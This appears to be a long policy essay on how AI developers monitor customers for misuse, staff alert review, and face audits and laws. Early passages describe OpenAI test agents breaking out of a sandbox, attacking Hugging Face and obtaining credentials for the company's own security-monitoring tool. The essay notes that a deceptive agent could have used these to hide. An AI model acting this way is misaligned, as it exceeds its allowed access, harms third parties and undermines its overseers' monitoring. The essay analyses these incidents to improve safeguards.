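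This supports OpenAI's lesson quite well, since the sandbox failed again even after a redesign and the monitoring compensated. But it is a single success. Layers of protection also help much less if one failure can disable several of them. On July 19 the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to hide, but a more deceptive agent might have. METR has since agreed to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run, which should provide a more independent test.

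The incidents also show that withholding a model from sale does not fully contain it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell and only a few employees used. Developers test their models with safeguards switched off, so a withheld model can run with fewer protections than the one on sale.

### Is monitoring of customers equally unreliable?

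OpenAI overlooked its own agents for weeks, so developers may not notice when one of their many customers does something similar. OpenAI responds that customers use its models under very different conditions. The agents in July ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests and without the usual instructions to stay within bounds. When OpenAI later added its production instructions and software to the same kind of test, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold in preliminary experiments. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI checked.

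The test also encouraged misbehaviour in ways that ordinary work doesn't. Of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, which made them more likely to join in the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The rate at which these agents broke into systems is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often customers' agents will.

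These are good reasons to expect fewer incidents among customers, but weaker reasons to expect faster detection. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but flagging is easy when the task openly asks for an exploit. It is harder to flag attackers who disguise their work, as the Chinese group GTG-1002 did.

The June 27 alert is the most worrying precedent. The security tool worked and responders quickly found the source, but they let the activity continue, perhaps because a hacking test seemed to explain it. Vetted penetration testers will trigger the same kind of alert, and their access will always provide an innocent explanation. They also face less blocking than ordinary customers, so their conditions are closer to those of the July tests. When a vetted customer triggers an alert, a developer should therefore be slower to accept the innocent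 explanation and should check that the target matches the authorised work.

Incomplete monitoring is another problem. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' coding work and gave less attention to research. OpenAI now also monitors frontier training and testing, but this adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. Developers may hesitate to use that much extra computing to monitor all their customers, especially those whose work looks routine.

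The incidents are a reason to trust developers' response times less, but only a modest reason to doubt that their software can recognise an attack. Developers could make their response times easier to trust by publishing how long customer alerts wait before someone acts on them. They could also plant simulated attacks in customer traffic without telling the reviewers, and measure how long it takes someone to stop each one.

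## What a developer's safeguards organisation would have to do

OpenAI's June 27 alert was of little use because nobody stopped the test. Detection prevents harm only if somebody has the job of responding and the power to stop the activity. A developer that sells a dangerous capability widely and relies on detection would need people for at least eight functions.

| Function | Who does it | Powers and records | How failure would show |
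|---|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting and re-vetting | Onboarding staff outside the sales team | Can refuse or reduce access; keep each proof and the date of the last check | Approved customers turn out to be fronts or to have changed owners |
| Contracts with resellers and cloud platforms | Lawyers and a partner manager | Can inspect a partner and suspend it; keep a list of the checks each partner makes | Nobody can trace a misuser behind a partner's account |
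| Logging | Security engineers | Can block traffic that leaves no record; count requests sold and requests recorded | The two counts differ |
| Alert review and investigation | Reviewers and specialists, day and night | Can suspend an account at once; record the time and reason for each decision | The queue grows, or victims notice attacks first |
| Sanctions | Head of investigations | Can do anything from warning a user to calling the police; keeps evidence | Banned users return, or similar cases end differently |
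| Appeals | Staff who took no part in the original decision | Can restore access; record what caused the mistake | Long waits, or many successful appeals |
| Sharing with other developers | Threat analysts and a lawyer | Can send technical traces; record who received what | An attacker banned by one developer carries on at the next |
| Stopping a sale | A named executive outside sales, with a deputy on call | Can withdraw a model or feature; records every attempt to overrule the decision | A known danger stays on sale |

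### Checking customers again

A check at sign-up shows only who the customer was that day. Criminals could later buy a customer company, or its one certified tester could leave. OpenAI's plan for cyber defence, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), makes vetting and monitoring stricter as a customer gets more powerful or permissive models. OpenAI automates the identity check for individuals, so it is easy to repeat, but checking organisations takes more work.

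Suppose a developer has 5,000 vetted organisations and each review takes two hours. Reviewing all of them every year would take 10,000 hours, or about five full-time staff. If it reviews the 500 with the most permissive access every year and the others every three years, it needs only two full-time staff. But a fixed schedule could leave a front company unreviewed for almost three years, so some events should trigger an immediate review, such as a new owner, a tenfold rise in use or a second serious alert.

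Re-vetting matters most for customers the developer can't monitor. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring might suit users who work with classified information. With such a customer, safety depends almost entirely on the developer having judged the customer correctly and on the customer's circumstances not having changed since.

### Making resellers and cloud platforms pass on the checks

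Vetting direct customers carefully achieves little if a reseller will sell the same access to anyone. A developer's contracts should therefore require resellers to vet their own customers to the same standard, attach an identifier to each end user's requests, keep records and report serious cases by a deadline. They should also require each reseller to put the same terms in its contracts with any further reseller, so that the checks still apply when access is resold more than once.

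The developer could test a reseller's vetting by having someone try to buy access with documents that should fail it. If four out of ten such purchases succeed, the reseller isn't doing the vetting it promised, and the developer should be ready to end its access.

Cloud platforms are harder to control. AWS says its ordinary abuse detection on Bedrock is fully automated, with nobody reading prompts or answers, although Fable traffic is an exception. A disguised attack may need a human to investigate it, and a contract could require the platform to employ someone to do so. The developer may have trouble insisting on this, because the platforms are also its investors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a valuable stake in Anthropic.

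### Keeping records that someone can use

The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers can search old logs for patterns their real-time systems missed. For example, when investigators learn how one group disguised its attack, they can look for the same disguise in last week's traffic. This works only while the logs exist, and if customers hold them, the developer has to arrange the search in advance.

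A dishonest reviewer could misuse the records by reading a bank's conversations or warning a suspect. OpenAI's plan includes limiting staff to the information they need to know and keeping detailed logs of activity on sensitive systems for investigators. Reviewers shouldn't be able to edit the logs of what they read.

### Thirteen reviewers, or half of one

In the earlier example, a detector watching a million accounts flagged 1,018 of them, of which 18 were malicious. If that many flags arrive every week and each takes 30 minutes to review, the developer needs 509 hours of review a week, or 13 full-time reviewers working 40 hours each. The 30 minutes is an assumption, as the Frontier Model Forum says only that human review is slow and hard to scale.

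| Weekly flags from a million accounts, 20 of them malicious | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 509 | 13 |
| It catches 100% instead | 20 | 1,000 | 510 | 13 |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead | 18 | 100 | 59 | 1.5 |
| A second automated stage confirms 90% of malicious flags and 2% of honest ones | 16 | 20 | 18 | 0.5 |
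| The second stage confirms 30% of honest flags because it makes similar mistakes | 16 | 300 | 158 | 4 |

A second stage saves a lot of work even if it shares many of the first stage's weaknesses, but in this example it wrongly dismisses two of the attackers that the detector found. The developer should therefore have people review a random sample of the alerts that the second stage dismisses.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many kinds of harm the developer looks for. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once, each for a particular kind of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flag 0.01% of accounts, and they flag different accounts, the total is back to 0.1% and the developer needs 13 reviewers again.

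Having slightly too few reviewers causes long delays. If 1,018 flags arrive each week and ten reviewers can handle 800, the queue grows by 218 a week. After ten weeks it contains 2,180 flags, and a new one waits almost three weeks unless someone moves it to the front. Sorting by severity helps, but an attacker who splits up his work may trigger only low-severity flags.

The organisation would also need reviewers at night and on weekends, which the average workload doesn't show. An alert at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours for a reviewer who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI's agents took less than 12 hours to go from reading Hugging Face's data to running commands on its servers. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees once holidays are included, so the half-time reviewer in the table could handle the number of flags but couldn't provide round-the-clock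 cover.

The developer then has to investigate the real cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign. If each of 18 malicious accounts takes an investigator just one week, the developer needs 18 investigators, more than the number of people reviewing alerts. Better detection software does little to reduce this number, because these flags are correct. Grouping accounts that belong to the same attacker could reduce it more.

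To save time, reviewers will also want to put penetration testers who keep getting flagged on a list of known false alarms. But if someone stole a listed tester's key, reviewers would dismiss the thief's alerts too. A safer rule would clear a tester only for a specific job, against a specific target, until a specific date.

### From a warning to the police

The sanctions in OpenAI's plan include stricter blocking, lower usage quotas, a fresh login, a lower access tier and removal. The steps short of removal are valuable because many flags are ambiguous. A fresh login takes an honest customer a minute and may stop a thief who has only a stolen session. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, API customers get warnings when harmful requests across their whole account pass certain thresholds.

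A developer shouldn't start with a warning for every customer who misuses a model. A warning may be enough for a curious student, but a professional attacker learns from it that he needs to hide better. When investigators suspect an attack is in progress, they should save the evidence, suspend the account and warn the victims before explaining anything to the customer.

Referral to the police raises the penalty S in the deterrence calculation, and the Frontier Model Forum includes it among the responses to severe cases. The developer needs a written threshold for referral and someone who must decide the same day. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the user but didn't tell the police. If the threshold were low, though, police would receive thousands of weak reports about people who had committed no crime, as they do from banks.

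### 11.4 million bans and 398,000 appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous six months. Spending 30 minutes reviewing each ban would have taken almost 5,500 full-time staff, so software must have made nearly all of the decisions. Anthropic's older, undated *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a similar division of work, in which rules trigger automatic action and people review edge cases and check the classifiers.

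The figures contain little information about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic doesn't give the reasons for the bans, which could include opening an account from an unsupported country as well as trying to write ransomware. The large rise might come from a few networks that open thousands of accounts at a time. The page also doesn't give the number of reviewers or how long they take.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans (10.6% of appeals). In late 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% (Anthropic, 2025). The rise could mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes or that it has become better at correcting them.

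If the appeals staff judged correctly, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the number would be 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because a fraudster with a hundred other accounts has little reason to appeal. Some successful appeals may also have come from guilty users who gave a convincing explanation.

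Appeals can take more staff than alerts. Anthropic received about 15,300 appeals a week, which would take about 64 full-time staff to review at ten minutes each. Its support page has warned that replies were taking longer than normal after a launch. A security firm that loses access while responding to a break-in can't wait as long as a hobbyist can. The developer should promise vetted customers a decision within hours and, if there is no sign of a stolen key, let them keep ordinary, less permissive access until then.

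At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team both enforces the rules and handles appeals. That's reasonable if a different person reviews each case afresh, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this happens. A developer should also send each overturned ban to the people who train the classifier, because otherwise the same customer may lose access again.

### Telling another developer about an attacker

An attacker can use one developer's model to find a flaw and another's to write the exploit, so each developer sees only part of the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They have a strong motive to cooperate on copying because it threatens their profits. OpenAI's plan would extend sharing to cyber abuse, including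 attackers' methods and infrastructure. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

American antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the companies weren't sure how much they could legally share and wanted clearer rules. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026 but hadn't issued them by the summer, according to AI Central.

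In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing a Supreme Court case about engineers, doubted that safety benefits can legally excuse harm to competition.

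The Chamber had asked these experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements directly limit competition. Telling a rival which internet addresses an attacker used is much easier to defend, as long as the companies don't also discuss prices, customers' contracts or launch dates. Security companies routinely exchange this kind of information about attackers. A developer that is still unsure could do what several of the Chamber's experts recommended and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan.

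Sharing a blacklist would be riskier than sharing evidence. Suppose three developers each wrongly ban 0.1% of honest customers. If each automatically copies the others' bans, up to 0.3% of honest customers lose access to all three models and are left without a supplier. A shared blacklist would also look more like a joint boycott. A developer that receives a warning should check its own records and then make its own decision. If the developer that sent the warning later overturns its ban, it has to tell everyone who received the warning.

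Privacy concerns also limit what developers can share. They can usually share a piece of malware or a jailbreak without naming anyone, but an email address identifies a person and a prompt may contain a victim's stolen data. The sender should remove whatever the recipient doesn't need, and the recipient should delete the rest after a fixed period. Removing and deleting this data makes it harder to match accounts across developers, so they will sometimes miss an attacker.

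### Who can say no to a large customer?

Suppose a customer pays $5 million a year, and investigators think there is a one-in-five chance that it is preparing attacks that would cost victims $50 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the developer should suspend the customer if that would stop the attacks. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, it would expect to lose $1 million by keeping the customer and $5 million by suspending it. A sales director whose bonus depends on the account has an even stronger incentive to accept the customer's explanation.

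This conflict can arise even when everyone is honest. The lost revenue is certain and appears in the next quarterly report, while the attack may never happen or may never be traced to the model. If the investigators work for the sales director, they will soon learn which questions are unwelcome. At NSO, the chief executive and the head of business reviewed every sale.

Having the safeguards unit report to someone outside sales would protect its investigators from account managers, but not from the pressure to maintain total revenue, which affects even the chief executive. The unit should therefore be able to suspend any customer immediately without approval. Anyone in the company who disagrees would have to request a reversal in writing, and the customer would stay suspended until someone outside sales decided.

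A board of directors can review every case in which the company restored a customer's access against its investigators' advice, and ask why. It can't judge individual alerts, and it meets too rarely to stop an attack. Only the board should be able to dismiss the head of safeguards, who should be able to speak to independent directors without the chief executive present. Directors with large shareholdings have some of the same conflict of interest as the executives.

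Paying safeguards staff a salary and bonus unrelated to sales removes the most direct temptation to put sales ahead of safeguards. But many technology employees own shares in their company. Losing one $5 million customer hardly affects the value of those shares, while withdrawing the company's main model could reduce it a lot. Pay reform therefore works better for decisions to suspend a customer than for decisions to withdraw a product.

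Bonuses can also make staff too strict. If the company penalises reviewers only for missed attacks, they will suspend every customer who looks odd, much as some banks report too many transactions as suspicious. It would be better to judge reviewers on simulated cases that include both disguised attackers and honest customers who look suspicious.

Whistleblower protection helps when the other arrangements fail. An employee who sees managers dismissing alerts needs a way to report it to the board or a regulator without losing his job or shares. But reports usually come late, and they depend on somebody knowing enough to complain. A reviewer who sees only his own queue may not realise that the company has stopped reading half of its alerts. Separate authority to suspend customers would prevent more harm because it can be used on the day of the alert.

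### An internal auditor who answers to the board

Someone also has to check whether the safeguards unit does its work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting a practice that banks and listed companies use. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board. Their head, the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan.

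Gomez and colleagues divide the scope of an audit into three levels. A model audit tests, for example, whether classifiers reliably block harmful answers. A system audit looks at access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response, while a governance audit examines who makes decisions and whether the board gets the right information. The model audit gives the most direct evidence about danger, but goes out of date fastest as people discover new jailbreaks. A governance audit is cheap and lasts longer, but a developer can have the right committees and still have controls that fail. Equifax, an American credit agency, had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, but had left a known vulnerability unpatched.

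For wide sale with detection, the system audit is probably the most important, because it can test whether an alert leads to action. Planting simulated attackers is a better test of this than re-examining a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose reviewers miss half of the 18 malicious accounts in the earlier example. Only nine of about 1,009 dismissed flags would be mistakes, so an auditor would have to re-examine about 285 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she planted 20 simulated attackers, she should see reviewers dismiss about ten.

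The company can employ all the auditors itself, outsource the work or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows the company less well and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, started in 2018 with fully outsourced auditors, later used a mixture and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

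Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. According to Gomez and colleagues, AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an audit of a classifier could be three models out of date before the next annual audit. They therefore suggest annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for the areas that change fastest. After an incident, auditors could do a quick review in six to eight weeks. Software could also check some controls continuously, such as whether every request leaves a record, but the software would need auditing too.

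The auditors' conclusions also depend on what the company lets them see. In a review of how staff handle alerts, the organisation chart would show who is responsible, and the written procedures would show what reviewers should do. Interviews and incident records would show what reviewers actually do, and the raw logs would show which alerts never reached them. An auditor who sees only the chart and the procedures can judge the system's design but can't tell whether it works. Because the logs are the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, time limits and different levels of access. If the company still refuses access, the auditor should state that she can give only limited assurance.

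This design is based on auditing standards and experience in other industries, but it has not been tested. A determined chief executive could weaken it by choosing a compliant audit chief or by persuading the board to ignore the findings. Internal auditors can't replace an external audit, but they can find problems much sooner because they already work at the company.

### What developers have disclosed

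Developers' published policies cover the decision to release a model in more detail than the daily work of policing its customers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies as of December 2025. All 12 included safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release (Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not), and eight set conditions for halting its development.

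A promise to halt is useful only if a particular person can carry it out against the wishes of people who want to sell. Under OpenAI's policy, for instance, an internal group called SAG reviews and approves descriptions of how the company's models could cause severe harm. Approving such a description before a launch is quite different from suspending a large customer on a Saturday night. None of the nine elements that METR compared covers staff pay or who may overrule such a suspension.

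Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in outside checks. Developers obtain security certificates and hire specialists to test particular models, but the paper found little evidence that anyone checks the organisation as a whole. The companies may do more internally than they publish. They could publish a good deal more without helping attackers, including how many people review alerts and how often a commercial manager gets a suspension reversed.

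### The price for small developers and poorer customers

Many of these costs don't shrink in proportion to the size of the company. With the same detector, a developer with 50,000 accounts would get about 51 flags a week, which would take 26 hours to review. It would still need five reviewers to keep one on duty at all times. That is 100 reviewers per million accounts, compared with 13 for the developer with a million accounts. The smaller company would also need experts in both hacking and biology if its model is dangerous in both fields.

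Small developers could share staff to review alerts at night, or sell through a cloud platform that reviews alerts for them. A start-up whose model has no dangerous capability needs very few of these safeguards. If the model does have one, the start-up may find it cheaper to sell only to 50 customers whom two employees know well. It could also avoid paying for monitoring by publishing the weights, which would be much worse for safety. Regulators should consider that making monitoring expensive for companies that sell access could lead some to publish their weights instead.

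Vetting customers in poorer countries may cost more than they pay, the same problem that leads banks to drop small money-transfer firms. The costs may be higher where business registers aren't online or few testers hold a recognised certificate. A public hospital can then lose access to defensive tools even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

OpenAI plans to reach small American hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries, such as security companies that monitor many clients' networks. It promises to expand access abroad over time with "trusted democratic allies and partners", which leaves out many of the places with the fewest security experts. A local intermediary could vet 500 hospitals more cheaply than a company in San Francisco, and the developer could subsidise the work. But if the intermediary is a government agency, it could use the vetting to deny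 protection to opposition parties and journalists, so rejected applicants would need a way to appeal directly to the developer.

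## Outside audits and legal duties

An internal auditor may find that nobody reads half of the alerts, but customers and governments will learn this only if the company tells them. A similar problem arises with listed companies' accounts, so an outside firm checks them and publishes an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for AI developers. The auditors would use confidential material to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Misuse by customers is one of four risks the audits would cover, along with unintended behaviour by models, theft of weights or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

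### How much does the auditor take on trust?

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mostly judge only one system, such as a model and its classifiers. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential records, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. The top two levels require even fewer assumptions, and an AAL-4 audit would rule out any deception big enough to matter.

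Suppose a developer claims that staff review every serious alert within an hour. The table shows roughly what an audit at each level could establish about that claim.

| Level | What the auditor could say about the claim | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The system raises alerts in tests, and the written procedure gives someone the job of reading them | Yes, as the best of current practice |
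| AAL-2 | Internal records and interviews with reviewers support the claim | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The claim holds across all the company's systems, unless it has gone to great lengths to deceive her | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The claim is true, and the company can't have hidden a second queue of alerts | Not yet |

So nobody can yet promise to catch a developer that sets out to deceive its auditors. But monitoring often fails through neglect. TD Bank didn't monitor most of its transactions, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert. An AAL-2 auditor could have found TD Bank's problem by comparing the transactions the bank processed with those it monitored, and OpenAI's by asking what happened after each alert.

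Outside audits go out of date as quickly as internal ones, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar mix of periodic, event-triggered and automated checks. They also want each report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. For instance, an audit of Fable 5.1's classifiers should have lapsed when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with far fewer blocks.

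Developers will worry about leaks, since the auditors may need to see model internals, training records and minutes of safety decisions. As with internal audits, they can restrict who reads the most sensitive documents and where. They can also have an AI model summarise documents that they can't share. Such summaries work only if the auditor can trust whoever runs the model, so they seem better suited to protecting secrets than to catching a company that lies.

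Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if audits became standard. Their proposal is still fairly candid about how little auditors can do today.

### Grading the promises

An auditor needs a standard to check the developer against, and the easiest one to find is the developer's own safety framework, its policy for preventing catastrophic harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They published a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each company and criterion, so that others could check their judgments.

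Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by adopting what others already do, though some of the shortfall is natural in a young industry. The gap between the combined best commitments and the median company was largest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

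The scores measure what companies have written down, which may not reflect how well they monitor customers or respond to alerts. Vague wording also limits what auditors can find, because they can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development.

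A newer set of grades, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again put Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It covers much more than written frameworks, so comparing it with the earlier scores doesn't show whether the frameworks improved. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last. The EU has some of the strictest AI laws but couldn't yet enforce the relevant ones, so Mistral's rank isn't good evidence that the laws fail.

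### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can comply with these duties by following the safety chapter of a Code of Practice, according to the *AI Act Documents* website. Developers that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, report serious incidents, and monitor their models after release.

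California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what such a failure would be.

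New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

California has also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These laws should make good auditors easier to find, but they don't require developers to hire them. On November 18, 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state require independent testing and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15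 days to 48 hours. The legislature couldn't take up new bills until December 7.

State legislators have mostly written developers' existing practices into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, passed. This helps explain why the laws contain so little about monitoring customers, since the companies' own frameworks also contain little about it.

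### Do these duties reach customers at all?

| Duty | Where it applies | What it could reveal about the monitoring of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | California now, New York from January 2027 | What the developer promises to do |
| Report incidents | The EU and California now, New York from January 2027 | Very serious harm that the developer knows about |
| Undergo an audit | Illinois from 2028 | Whether anyone reads the alerts, if the auditor looks |

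If a law only requires a developer to publish its framework, the developer decides how much monitoring to promise. If it promises that staff will review serious alerts within an hour, California can fine it for taking a week, but that delay may be legal if it promises only "appropriate monitoring". Lawyers will therefore advise companies to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

The duty to report incidents leaves out most misuse by customers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Someone who used Claude to extort 17 organisations, choosing the targets himself, would fall far outside this definition. The Chinese group GTG-1002 probably would too, since people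 made the important decisions and nobody has reported damage on the scale the law describes.

Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have counted as a critical incident under SB 53, which includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses a wider definition. Three of its four triggers for a report don't require any harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, is narrower. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

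Reporting rules miss any customer misuse that the developer hasn't noticed. They may even discourage developers from looking, since a company with worse monitoring has fewer embarrassing incidents to report. An audit avoids this problem if the auditor checks how thoroughly the developer looks for misuse.

The size of the fines matters too. In the earlier example, a developer expected to lose $1 million by keeping a suspicious customer and $5 million by suspending it. A guaranteed fine of $1 million would raise the cost of keeping the customer to $2 million, still less than the cost of suspension. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If keeping the customer counted as a violation and drew the maximum penalty, suspension would be cheaper by the fifth day. The EU's maximum fine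 is much higher, at $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

Cloud platforms and resellers, which often see the customer's requests when the developer doesn't, get little attention in these laws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed in October that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. This would also spread the blame for an incident more widely, which is in OpenAI's interest. But a platform that prevents the developer from monitoring its customers should have a legal duty to monitor them itself.

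### What companies had actually done by December

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished a framework for testing the models by the beginning of August but hadn't published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal whether a test took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT‑6 Astra and found the process productive, but outsiders can't tell whether the model passed or what passing would mean.

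On September 29, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has described his approach as "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By early December, nobody appeared to have published an audit under the accord.

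Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch managers make a decision that a visiting auditor would have to reconstruct from the minutes. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such evaluators mandatory and giving them "employee-like access". He said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps in his proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He gave the example of a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which doesn't show that evaluators had started work.

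METR's agreement to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run is more specific than any of these pledges, but it concerns OpenAI's own agents. No comparable outside check of how a developer monitors its customers seems to be public.

Congress hadn't passed a general law on frontier AI by early December either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. She might go ahead without him. One dispute was over state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from adding requirements for audits and incident reports, which could have undone Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats will control both houses from January,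 which should improve the revision's chances, but Trump has opposed anything he thinks would slow the industry.

### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November that names no authors, would have the government do the checking. Federal agencies and national laboratories would first agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that determine, for example, which laboratories may handle Ebola. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

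A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models. While the company is still building a model, the examiners would check that its safeguards match the hazard level. Regulators already station staff at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon does the same at its contractors' factories.

A common scale would solve the problem of vague promises, because the company would no longer choose its own standard. But a biosafety level stays the same for years, while an AI capability that justifies strict vetting may be available in a free open-weight model within months. The agencies would have to lower levels as well as raise them, and officials rarely want to declare something less dangerous.

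The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions, but some decisions involve both, such as keeping a large customer that the developer's own investigators suspect of preparing attacks. Unless the law settles in advance whether examiners may review such decisions, the company will say that they have no right to see the customer's file.

The usual objection to resident examiners is capture. People who share an office with a company for years may start to see its problems from its side, or hope to work there. Supervision can also fail, as it did at TD Bank, whose own monitoring failed for six years under federal oversight. Regulators can rotate examiners between companies and make them wait before taking a job in the industry, which should reduce capture but won't ensure that they notice every problem.

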